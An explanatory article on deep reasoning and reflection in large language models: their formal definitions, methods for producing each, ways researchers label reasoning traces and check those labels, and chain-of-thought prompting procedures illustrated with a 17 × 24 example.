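# Deep reasoning and reflection in large language models: two groups of behaviour and the methods for each

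## What deep reasoning and reflection mean

Deep reasoning and reflection are two kinds of behaviour that large language models show when they write out their reasoning before answering. In deep reasoning, a model builds an argument in which each step depends on earlier ones. In reflection, it returns to something it has already written, judges it, and keeps or changes it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) describes these as two key groups of behaviour, each with its own methods. Methods for deep reasoning include prompts, control over how the model generates text, and targeted training. Methods for reflection use cycles of feedback followed by refinement. The division comes from *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025), a survey posted in March 2025.

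### Background

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The amount of computation per token is roughly fixed, so a model that must answer a hard question immediately can do little computation before answering. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them as input for later ones.

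The reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Reasoning written as a sequence of intermediate steps is called chain-of-thought, after a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that showed models solve more problems when prompted to write such steps. At first users had to ask for the steps, but OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were trained to write long traces without being asked. "Reasoning model" usually means a model like these.

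Reasoning traces cost money, and outsiders often cannot read them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says they can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The company hides these tokens, bills them as output and offers a summary. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 tokens are reasoning tokens, so the user pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162. Hidden traces also limit research. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) counts signs of self-correction in reasoning traces, but had only summaries for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Chen, Wu and colleagues warn against reading even a complete trace as a record of the mechanism inside the model. "Deep reasoning" and "reflection" therefore refer to what can be observed in the text.

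Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two common forms of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further by learning to imitate example outputs. This is called distillation if a stronger model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, something scores its attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the answer with the known one or runs tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers often use both forms of training. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) summarises recent practice as fine-tuning on long chains-of-thought and then applying reinforcement learning, which for DeepSeek-R1 rewards correct final answers.

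Most claims about either behaviour rest on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. In a typical evaluation, such as the one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response, rounds it if necessary, and checks whether it equals the reference answer, but nobody grades the reasoning. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the first answers from the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus were correct on 1,220 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, an accuracy of 92.5%.

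That figure reflects the set-up as much as the model. Zhang capped each trace at 1,024 tokens, and 650 of the 1,319 first-round traces hit the cap before finishing. Any answer the program could not find counted as wrong.

The size and difficulty of the benchmark matter too. One question changes the score by less than a tenth of a point on GSM8K, but by more than three points on AIME 2024, which has thirty problems from an American school competition. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore ran every AIME problem 32 times in *First Try Matters*. The best models had already passed 95% on the easier Math500 by then, so a new method could gain less than five points. Some papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. This is never lower than the average accuracy of a single attempt, so it can overstate the accuracy for someone who receives only one answer.

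### The definitions

Chen and colleagues start from the short chain-of-thought and define the longer kind by loosening its rules. A short chain is

$$CoT_S = \mathcal{R}\big(\{n_i\}_{i=1}^{k} \,\big|\, (k \le \mathcal{B}_s) \wedge (j=1 \Leftrightarrow \forall i \le k,\; n_i \to n_{i+j}) \wedge (\forall i \ne j \le k,\; n_i \ne n_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the model, $n_i$ is the $i$-th "logical node" (for practical purposes, one step), and $k$ is the number of steps. The conditions after the bar are restrictions on the chain. With $k \le \mathcal{B}_s$, the number of steps stays under a bound. The part with the arrow lets each step lead only to the one directly after it, since the offset $j$ can only be 1. The last part rules out any two steps being the same, so the chain never returns to an earlier point. (The letter $j$ changes its meaning along the way, from an offset to the position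 of another step.)

Deep reasoning raises the bound:

$$k \le \mathcal{B}_s \;\rightarrowtail\; k \le \mathcal{B}_l \wedge \mathcal{B}_s \ll \mathcal{B}_l$$

The tailed arrow means "relaxes to", and $\mathcal{B}_l$ is the bound for a long chain, much larger than $\mathcal{B}_s$. The formula doesn't specify a value for either bound, so there is no particular step at which a chain becomes deep.

Reflection drops the ban on returning:

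$$\forall i \ne j \le k,\; n_i \ne n_j \;\rightarrowtail\; \exists i < j \le k,\; n_i = n_j$$

With reflection, the chain may return at some position $j$ to a step $n_i$ that it had already reached. Reflection differs in kind from depth. A thousand-step proof that never returns to an earlier step is deep but has no reflection. A three-line answer can include reflection if it ends with a check, even though it has hardly any depth.

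Taken alone, the formula for reflection is too generous. A model stuck in a loop, repeating the same sentence, would satisfy it. The real work falls to the two operations into which Chen and colleagues divide reflection. The first is feedback:

$$\mathcal{F}_i,\, n_j \leftarrow \text{Feedback}(CoT_L^i)$$

$CoT_L^i$ is the long chain up to step $i$, that is, $\{n_1, \dots, n_i\}$. Feedback takes this whole path and returns a judgement $\mathcal{F}_i$ and, if something is wrong, the nearest earlier step $n_j$ that is still correct. Then comes refinement:

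$$\tilde{n}_{i+1} \leftarrow \text{Refine}(n_{i+1} \mid CoT_L^i,\, \mathcal{F}_i,\, n_j)$$

A revised step, $\tilde{n}_{i+1}$, replaces the step that would have come next, $n_{i+1}$. The revised step depends on the path so far, the judgement, and the step the chain has returned to.

### An example: 17 × 24

Suppose a model writes the following.

| Line | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | Deep reasoning |
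| 2 | That is 340 + 68 | Deep reasoning |
| 3 | 340 + 68 = 398 | Deep reasoning (with a slip) |
| 4 | Check: 398 ÷ 17 is about 23.4, not a whole number, so 398 is wrong | Feedback |
| 5 | Back to the sum: 340 + 68 = 408 | Refinement |
| 6 | 408 ÷ 17 = 24, as it should be | Feedback |

The labels depend on what each line does in the argument. Line 3 is wrong but keeps its label because it carries the calculation forward. Line 4 also does a calculation, a division, but it is there to check line 3. Real traces are seldom as tidy as this one.

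In the notation above, the slip is at $i = 3$. $CoT_L^3$ is lines 1 to 3, $\mathcal{F}_3$ is the verdict that 398 is wrong, and $n_j$ is line 2, the last correct step. Without the check, the next step would have been "the answer is 398"; refinement changes this to 408. The example does not quite fit the formula, because the check takes up a line of the trace, whereas in the formula, feedback is an operation on the chain rather than a step in it.

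The division in line 4 shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. To go back to line 2, the model must also work out that the split into 340 and 68 was correct and the addition was wrong. Divisibility by 17 is also a weak test. If the model had written 391, the division would have given a whole number, 23, and only comparing it with 24 would have revealed the mistake. Feedback can be incomplete or mistaken, like any other step. Line 6, which makes this comparison, is feedback that requires no refinement.

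Researchers have built almost the same labels into training. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), each step of a trace is a solution step, an error-detection step or a fixed step. Lines 1 to 5 fit these types directly, but line 6 doesn't, because an error-detection step signals that the previous step is incorrect and there is no separate type for a check that passes.

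### Exploration

The survey has a third group, exploration, in which the model tries alternative lines of argument. Formally it loosens the rule that each step leads only to the next:

$$j=1 \Leftrightarrow \forall i \le k,\; n_i \to n_{i+j} \;\rightarrowtail\; \exists m,\; \forall i,j \le m,\; n_i \to n_{i+j}$$

so that from one step the model can pursue up to $m$ others in parallel. For 17 × 24 it might also work out 17 × 25 − 17, which is 425 − 17 = 408, and compare. Sampling many complete solutions and taking a majority vote is exploration too, and so is Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through branching partial solutions. Exploration need not involve reflection: one can open a second route without having judged the first. It can be expensive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, put the cost of Tree of Thoughts on a small arithmetic puzzle at about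 a hundred times that of an ordinary chain-of-thought. In practice exploration and reflection often come together, since a model that finds a mistake may well try another route.

### Within a trace and across passes

The model may have written the check in line 4 unprompted, in the same continuous generation as everything before it. This is reflection within a trace. Or the model may have stopped at 398, and a program may then have called it again with the question, its answer, and a request to review them. This is reflection across passes. Earlier systems needed these separate calls in order to reflect. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) contrasts Self-Refine, which fed drafts and criticism back to a model over several calls, with newer models that revisit their steps inside one generation.

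Kang and colleagues study reflection within a trace. They locate each point where the model derives a possible final answer, which they call a candidate answer. They count everything up to the first candidate as forward reasoning and everything after it as reflection. In the example, reflection starts after line 3. The rule is practical, but it misses any checking the model does before its first candidate.

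Zhang's experiments test reflection across passes. In the second call, the same model receives the original question, its earlier answer and an instruction to refine that answer. It gets no search results, tools or outside hints about whether the answer was right. Revision under these conditions is called intrinsic self-correction. Some protocols add a call between the first answer and the revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a critic prompt for this call, under which the model must list demonstrable errors or report that it found none, and may not offer a new answer. Feedback and refinement are therefore in separate texts.

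Comparing a model's answers before and after a second pass shows how many it corrected and how many it spoiled. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of the 99 answers that had been wrong, a recovery rate of 27%, and spoiled 31 of the 1,220 that had been right, a harm rate of 2.5%. Its total of correct answers fell by only four, to 1,216. The total fell despite the higher recovery rate because far more answers had been right than wrong before the second pass.

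There are good reasons to expect the two arrangements to behave differently. When a model checks its work within a trace, it has all its earlier reasoning in context. In a second pass, it may have only the answer. OpenAI's description of an ordinary multi-step conversation, for example, has input and output carrying over from one step to the next, but not reasoning tokens. A request to review is also a hint that something may be wrong. Finally, reinforcement learning on whole traces trains whatever checks they contain, but the model may have had little practice in reviewing a finished answer on request.

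Papers nonetheless cite results on one as if they settled the other. They usually cite the finding by Huang and colleagues that models do not reliably correct their reasoning when a follow-up request asks them to review it without outside feedback. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, discusses phrases like "let me recompute" from inside reasoning steps, then cites this finding to qualify their value. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives the general difficulty of self-correction without outside information as a reason to doubt that models can repair a shaky step during generation. The researchers tried such repairs anyway, and results improved overall, though they varied somewhat between settings.

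Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, plant an error in a trace, cut the trace off there and have the model continue. They explicitly distinguish any repair the model then makes from prompted review. That distinction seems right, and a claim that "models can't self-correct" is hard to assess without knowing which of the two it refers to.

### Methods for each, and where the border blurs

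The table lists the main methods. Most of it follows Chen and colleagues, but the row on prompting follows Chen, Wu and colleagues, who count prompting as a method for deep reasoning.

| Behaviour | What one can change | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reasoning | The prompt | A request to work step by step; worked examples |
| Deep reasoning | The form of the steps | Ordinary language; program code or symbolic notation; "latent" steps, which stay inside the network as numbers |
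| Deep reasoning | Training | Imitation of solutions from people, stronger models or large-scale search; learning from the model's own attempts |
| Reflection | Feedback on the whole answer | A model trained to score answers (outcome reward model); a fixed rule, such as a comparison with the known answer; a language model as judge |
| Reflection | Feedback on single steps | A model trained to score steps (process reward model); a language model prompted to criticise each step; results from running code |
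| Reflection | Refinement | A prompt to revise; supervised fine-tuning on corrected mistakes; reinforcement learning on the model's own corrections |

Liu and colleagues see generalisation as the main difficulty of deep reasoning, as performance drops sharply once problems are more complex than those in training. For reflection, they name two problems. Each further round requires another model call, and the results depend on the model's own ability, so a weak model gives poor feedback and can make more errors the more it reflects. The extra calls apply to reflection across passes, while reflection within a trace uses extra tokens.

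The methods overlap more than the table shows. Chen and colleagues list STaR, a method in which a model samples solutions and trains on those that reach the correct answer, under both training for deep reasoning and feedback. They list DeepSeek-R1 under feedback, refinement and exploration. The categories overlap because marking a final answer as correct counts as feedback under the definitions above, even though training uses that feedback to change the model rather than to revise the answer.

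A model might attempt 17 × 24 many times during training. In some attempts it goes straight to 408. In others it reaches 398, notices the mistake and corrects it to 408. A reward for the correct final answer is the same in both cases, so training makes the model more likely both to calculate correctly the first time and to correct its mistakes. Afterwards, the model may get the answer right the first time and have nothing to correct. Better scores after this kind of training are therefore not evidence, on their own, that a model has become better at reflection.

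*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field without reference to these behaviours. It sorts methods by when the improvement happens (at the time of answering or through training) and by what the system consists of (a model alone, a model with tools, or several models that exchange messages). A check that a model has learned to make inside its trace then counts as learning to reason, a review in a second call counts as extra computation at the time of answering, and a check with a calculator counts as the work of a model with tools. The survey treats feedback and refinement as components of a system, with a verifier that scores a step and a refiner that modifies it. This scheme is probably more useful for someone deciding what to build or whether to pay for training, but it does not separate a model that reasons further from one that checks its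 work.

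## Telling the two apart in a reasoning trace

To measure how much deep reasoning or reflection a trace contains, a researcher splits the trace into steps, chooses a set of categories, labels each step with one of them, and compares a sample of the labels with human labels. Each choice affects the result, so two papers can report very different amounts of reflection for the same model.

### Cutting the trace into steps

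A reasoning trace is easiest to split at blank lines. *ReflCtrl* (2025) does this because reasoning models put blank lines between chunks of text fairly consistently. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that line breaks in R1's traces do not reliably separate one thought from the next, so they read traces by hand and marked longer phases.

Any count of reflection depends on the size of the unit. In the 17 × 24 example, lines 4 to 6 are half of the steps if each line counts as one step. *FoE* (2026) treats each unbroken stretch of self-checking or self-doubt as one instance of reflection, so those three lines could count as a single instance.

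### Choosing the categories

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) look for four behaviours. Verification means checking a result and backtracking means dropping an approach that has failed, so both are reflection. Subgoal setting means naming an intermediate target and backward chaining means working from the desired outcome towards the starting point, so both are deep reasoning.

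Telling these behaviours apart requires rules. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same four behaviours. In its instructions, discovering a failure counts as verification, and only the change of course that follows counts as backtracking. By that rule, line 4 of the example would be verification. Line 5 is probably backtracking, though it redoes a sum rather than trying a new approach. When a model does try a new approach, backtracking overlaps with exploration.

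Gandhi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that such labels are useful. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. (From 25, 30, 3 and 4 one can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Qwen, which already verified and backtracked before training, reached about 60% accuracy. Llama, which rarely did either, reached 30%. Llama caught up with Qwen when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning. Correct answers and extra tokens can't explain the gain, because examples with wrong answers worked just as well and placeholder text of the same length left Llama at around 30–35%.

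When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more frequent and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. A single count of "reasoning steps" would not have shown this. The pattern may be particular to Countdown, where guessing and checking works well. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each survived training when the examples paired it with backtracking alone.

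Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into phases. The model first defines the problem. In the "bloom" cycle, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders that work in reconstruction cycles and ends with a final decision. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, using the researchers' rules and examples. The problem definition and final decision were about the same length in every task, and most of the variation in length came from the reconstruction cycles.

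The bloom cycle is mostly deep reasoning, but reconstruction mixes different behaviours. The researchers call a new approach that runs to completion a re-bloom, which combines exploration with deep reasoning. They call a return to something the model has already examined rumination, which is reflection but often repetitive. R1 repeated itself word for word more on harder mathematics problems. In one trace, the model had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It found the correct answer, 720, in its first cycle, then tried another method and got 240. It returned to 240 in a later cycle and had reached 480 by the twentieth.

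Two further schemes are closer to the survey's three groups. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels each stretch of a trace by its relation to the one before. *The Molecular Structure of Thought* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the three groups and adds "normal operation" for routine calculation and restatement.

| Scheme | Deep reasoning | Reflection | Other or mixed |
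|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Subgoal setting, backward chaining | Verification, backtracking | |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Bloom cycle | Rumination | Problem definition, re-bloom, final decision |
| Jiang and colleagues | Continuous logic | Verification, backtracking | Exploration |
| Chen, Du and colleagues | Deep reasoning | Self-reflection | Exploration, normal operation |

The last scheme defines deep reasoning more narrowly than the others. Lines 2 and 3 of the example carry the calculation forward, but they are plain arithmetic, so they would count as normal operation.

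### Assigning the labels

**Keyword counts** take the least work. *ReflCtrl* marks a chunk as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". This method misses checks that use other words, like line 6 of the example, and counts a "wait" even when no check follows. Researchers also disagree about what the words indicate. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists "alternatively" under backtracking, while Chen, Du and colleagues list it under self-reflection. The word could just as well introduce exploration.

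A change in the count is therefore hard to interpret. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found words such as "wait", "rethink" and "verify" in 309 of 500 responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning the model on traces that set out the physics before calculating, they found them in five. Accuracy on PhysReason, one of their benchmarks, hardly changed (51.8% before, 50.3% after). The model may have checked less because it had less need to, or it may have kept checking without using those words.

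**A language model as judge** reads each step and assigns it a category from written definitions. It can recognise a check that contains no keyword if the definitions allow it. The prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if the step refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, and it excludes calculations. Line 6 is a division with "as it should be" at the end, so this judge would probably miss it, much as a keyword count would. To prevent the opposite error, the prompt in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) classifies a response as containing no reflection if it states confidence in its answer without checking anything.

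**Conversion into a tree** adds the position of each step in the argument. LCoT2Tree, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, works in five stages:

1. A language model (DeepSeek-V3) writes a numbered sketch of the trace's main steps.
2. The tool cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cue words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps in the sketch.
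4. It labels each thought as continuing, exploring, backtracking from or verifying the thought before.
5. The tool builds the tree. A thought at a later step than the previous one becomes its child. A thought that returns to step *s* starts a new branch from the most recent node at step *s* − 1.

Suppose the sketch for 17 × 24 has three steps: (1) split the product, (2) add the parts, and (3) confirm the result. The check in line 4 belongs to step 3. Line 5, the correction, returns to step 2, so the tool attaches it next to line 3 as a second branch from the split.

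The shape of the tree helps predict whether the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses per model and benchmark, half of them correct, and trained classifiers to identify the correct ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a classifier given only the length of the response was right 69.8% of the time on average, and one given the tree was right 75.4%. The average gain across five models was 5.6 points. The gain was under two points for every model on code, and ranged from 7 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Responses with wrong answers often branched too much or too little.

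The tool cuts at cue words, so it doesn't separate a check that lacks one from the larger thought around it. A tree's shape also doesn't capture the content of the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found well-formed trees that ended in wrong answers because the model had misread the problem or miscalculated, and poorly formed ones that reached the right answer by guessing. The method is also expensive because it calls a large model repeatedly.

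### Checking the labels against people

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), people and a judge model agreed 89% of the time on whether a trace contained verification, but kappa was only 0.65. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement. Kappa was 0.58 on whether the verification was strong or weak. This quality label matters because most of the verification was shallow. Among QwQ-32B's traces with verification, 94.8% merely reconsidered the verdict and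 1.2% corrected something. Kang and colleagues likewise found that reflection in reasoning models mostly confirms the answer the model already had.

Agreement tends to be higher on coarse questions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two people judged whether each of 100 traces mainly tried to solve its problem or concluded that the problem was unsolvable, and each reached a kappa of 0.94 with the judge model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.71 for whether a trace contained any backtracking.

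Single steps are harder to label. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) sorts spans of text into eight operations. Three people labelled each of 84 spans, and their agreement was 0.67 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers. GPT-5 matched the majority on 64 spans (76%), so about one in four such labels is likely to differ from what most people would choose. Averages can also hide categories with poor agreement. In *BiasTrace* (2026), kappa between people and the judge ranged from 0.84 for the best label to below 0.3 for two that the researchers dropped.

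Some checks are weaker than they look. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.909 for its step labels. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases found. But one person produced the reference labels for 30 traces by editing the model's labels, and the paper acknowledges that labelling from scratch would probably lower the agreement. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* found agreement of about 94% between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which shows that their labels are consistent but not that they are correct, since both models can make the same mistake.

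### Transition graphs and the molecule analogy

Chen, Du and colleagues ask which behaviour tends to follow which. They split traces at line breaks and full stops and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct label each move from one step to the next. On 200 examples, its labels matched human ones with an average F1 score above 0.85 across the categories. The model was given only the current step and the one before it, so it could not confirm that, say, step 100 went back to step 10. When a step fitted several categories equally well, self-reflection took priority, which probably inflates its share.

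From the labels, the researchers calculated $P(b' \mid b)$, the probability that behaviour $b'$ comes directly after behaviour $b$. The four behaviours give sixteen of these probabilities, which make up the transition graph. The example has six lines, and therefore five moves. If the judge labels the moves normal, normal, reflection, reflection, reflection, then normal operation is followed by itself half the time and by reflection half the time, and reflection is always followed by reflection.

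The graphs for DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model with public weights) correlated above 0.9 with one another once the sample exceeded 2,000 examples. Chen, Du and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning models share a stable structure. That conclusion seems too strong, because a few large numbers can dominate the correlation. Suppose that, whatever the previous step was, model A moves to normal operation 70% of the time, deep reasoning 15%, exploration 10% and reflection 5%, while for model B the figures are 60%, 15%, 10% and 15%. The correlation between them is 0.99, even though model B reflects three times as often.

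This may be why gpt-oss resembles R1 so closely in these graphs, even though Marjanović and colleagues found that gpt-oss's traces on a mathematics benchmark were much shorter than R1's and lacked its reconstruction cycles.

#### What the chemistry adds

In the analogy, deep reasoning is like a covalent bond, which forms the backbone of a molecule. Reflection is like a hydrogen bond, which folds the chain back on itself, and exploration is like the weak van der Waals forces between distant parts. The researchers support this with attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

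$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score. If one defines "energy" as $E_{ij} = -s_{ij}$, this has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives the probability of a state from its energy. But that is true of standard attention on any text, so it is not evidence about reasoning. The paper itself describes the energy as a convenient way of rewriting the scores.

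The measured scores fall in the expected order. In a model trained on QwQ's traces, they were 61.2 for deep reasoning, 34.4 for reflection and 16.9 for exploration. However, the researchers measured deep reasoning between neighbouring steps and reflection towards whichever earlier step was most similar, so the difference in scores could come from the choice of steps rather than the kind of behaviour. Their proof of the order places deep reasoning at a distance of one step, reflection further away and exploration furthest, and assumes that the relevant similarity declines with distance, so the order follows almost directly. The chemistry analogy provides memorable names, but it is hard to find a prediction in it that could not be made from the transition graph alone.

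#### What the distances show

The claim that reflection "folds" a trace is based on the distances between its steps. The researchers represented each step's content as a vector, then used t-SNE to plot the vectors in two or three dimensions. They report that 72.56% of steps after deep reasoning stayed within a distance of 3, while separate groups of steps were generally more than 5.6 apart, and that 81.72% of reflection steps were close to a group that had formed earlier.

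t-SNE tries to keep near neighbours together. It does not preserve the distances between separate groups or the sizes of groups, and the picture can change with the settings and the random starting point. The 81.72% figure is about near neighbours, so it is on firmer ground than any comparison with the gap of 5.6. What it lacks is a baseline. Two lines of the same calculation share numbers and vocabulary, so many steps that are not reflection may also land near an earlier one. Nearness shows similar content, and a step that merely repeats an earlier one would count as folding back.

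The paper also reports that reflection shrinks the volume around the steps from 35.2 to 31.2, but this comparison means little because t-SNE has no fixed scale.

#### Replacing the keywords

Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether models learn behaviours or just words like "wait" by altering these keywords in QwQ's traces and fine-tuning models on the result. The models learned more slowly from the altered traces but reached similar accuracy with enough training. The main text describes one dataset with the keywords replaced and one with them removed, but the appendix describes two sets of replacements, with "wait" becoming "hold on" in one and "let's slow down" in the other. The experiment therefore shows that models don't need the particular word. It is weaker evidence that they can do without any verbal signal, since "hold on" signals the same thing as "wait".

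#### Fine-tuning on different traces

The researchers then compared training traces from three reasoning models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on 20,000 traces from each model.

| Student model | Before | R1 traces | QwQ traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 48.9% |
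| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 52.8% | 57.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 37.5% | 55.4% | 66.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Base | 21.6% | 18.4% | 53.5% | 49.2% |

Traces from strong reasoning models usually helped a lot, though R1's made the last student worse. The transition graphs of R1 and gpt-oss correlate at up to 0.95, but their traces produced results more than ten points apart for three of these five students. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 39.3% with gpt-oss traces alone, but only 31.6% to 37.9%, depending on the order, with half the traces from each model.

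As a weak source of traces, the researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they showed one randomly chosen R1 trace and asked to solve problems in that style. Its solutions had only six to eight steps, and models trained on them became much less accurate. Substantial gains appeared only when the researchers chose examples with a closely matching mix of behaviours. Human solutions also failed to reproduce the gains from R1's traces, but that comparison used just 50 traces of each kind, too few to settle whether human reasoning is poor training material.

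The most useful test of the transition graph is Mole-Syn, a method for producing traces without copying a reasoning model's text. An ordinary model writes the trace one step at a time, prompted at each step to use a behaviour drawn at random from a reasoning model's graph. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 39.6% to 36.5% after training on plain traces from an ordinary Qwen model, but rose to 44.3% with Mole-Syn traces based on QwQ's graph. Training on QwQ's own traces gave 46.3%. This suggests that a student model can learn something from the mix of behaviours. It is less clear whether their order matters, because none of the paper's tables includes a run with the same prompts in random order.

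Some of the other results look like copying errors. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the six scores after training on Gemini's traces are identical to the six after training on summaries of gpt-oss traces, and the scores for Claude's traces are identical to those for summaries of QwQ traces. The duplication weakens the paper's claim that summarising a trace protects it from imitation.

### The text and the computation behind it

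Even perfect labels would leave out checks that a model makes without writing them down, and would include written checks that have no effect on the answer.

Gandhi and colleagues saw what looks like checking that the model did not write down. Earlier in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations without comment until it found the right one. It must have had some way of recognising when to stop, but a keyword count or a judge that looks for written verification would record a decline in verification.

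Marjanović and colleagues found mismatches in the other direction. R1 would express confidence in a result and then examine it again, so its stated confidence did not reliably predict whether it would keep checking. In some tasks, its final answer differed from the one its trace had reached. They treat this as a preliminary finding, based on a fairly small number of traces.

There is also evidence that the labels correspond to something inside the model. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* found that the eight operations could be told apart from a model's internal activity while it wrote them, across several models and most clearly in the middle layers. If the labels reflected only word choice, the separation should be about as good at the input, where the words enter the network. But the study kept only correct responses, and it shows a correlation. A model could be in a distinct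 "checking" state while writing a check that makes no difference to its answer. Finding out whether the check matters requires changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, as Jia and Mu do by planting errors.

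## Prompting a model to reason in steps

The easiest way to get deep reasoning from a model is to ask for it in the prompt. Researchers published three ways to do this in 2022. Many models now write out steps without being asked, so it is unclear whether asking still helps.

### Three procedures

The original procedure puts worked examples in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight solved problems by hand and placed them before the new one. A one-example version for 17 × 24 might be:

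> Problem: 13 × 15. Solution: 13 × 10 = 130 and 13 × 5 = 65. 130 + 65 = 195. The answer is 195.
>
> Problem: 17 × 24. Solution:

When the examples in a prompt include worked steps, the model follows the same pattern and writes its working before its answer. On GSM8K, worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to 56.9%, from 17.9% with answer-only examples. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with answer-only examples. On problems that needed a single step, accuracy rose very little or fell.

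Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added one sentence:

> What is 17 × 24? Let's think step by step.

A program then calls the model again with the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and takes the model's continuation as the answer. On GSM8K, this method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%, while prompting with eight worked examples raised it to 48.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

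The size of a gain also depended on how the researchers obtained the direct answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, prompting text-davinci-002 to reason in steps raised its score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one answer phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. A score of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions probably means that most responses contained no usable answer.

In the third procedure, decomposition, the model splits a problem into easier questions and answers them in order (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*). For example, if a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 58, the model could first work out how many pencils the school bought, then how many are left.

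1. The first prompt asks for the split: "To find how many pencils are left, what do we need to know first?" The model replies, "How many pencils did the school buy?"
2. The second prompt contains the problem and that question. The model answers 408.
3. The third prompt contains the problem, the first question with its answer, and the original question. The model answers 408 − 58 = 350.

Each prompt also includes a few examples of the same kind of split or solution. The method did best on problems longer than those in the examples. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a list, with example lists of two and three words. On lists of twelve, accuracy was 31.8% with ordinary worked examples and 74.0% with least-to-most. On SCAN, which requires turning commands like "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions, accuracy was 16.2% with ordinary worked examples and 99.7% with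 least-to-most.

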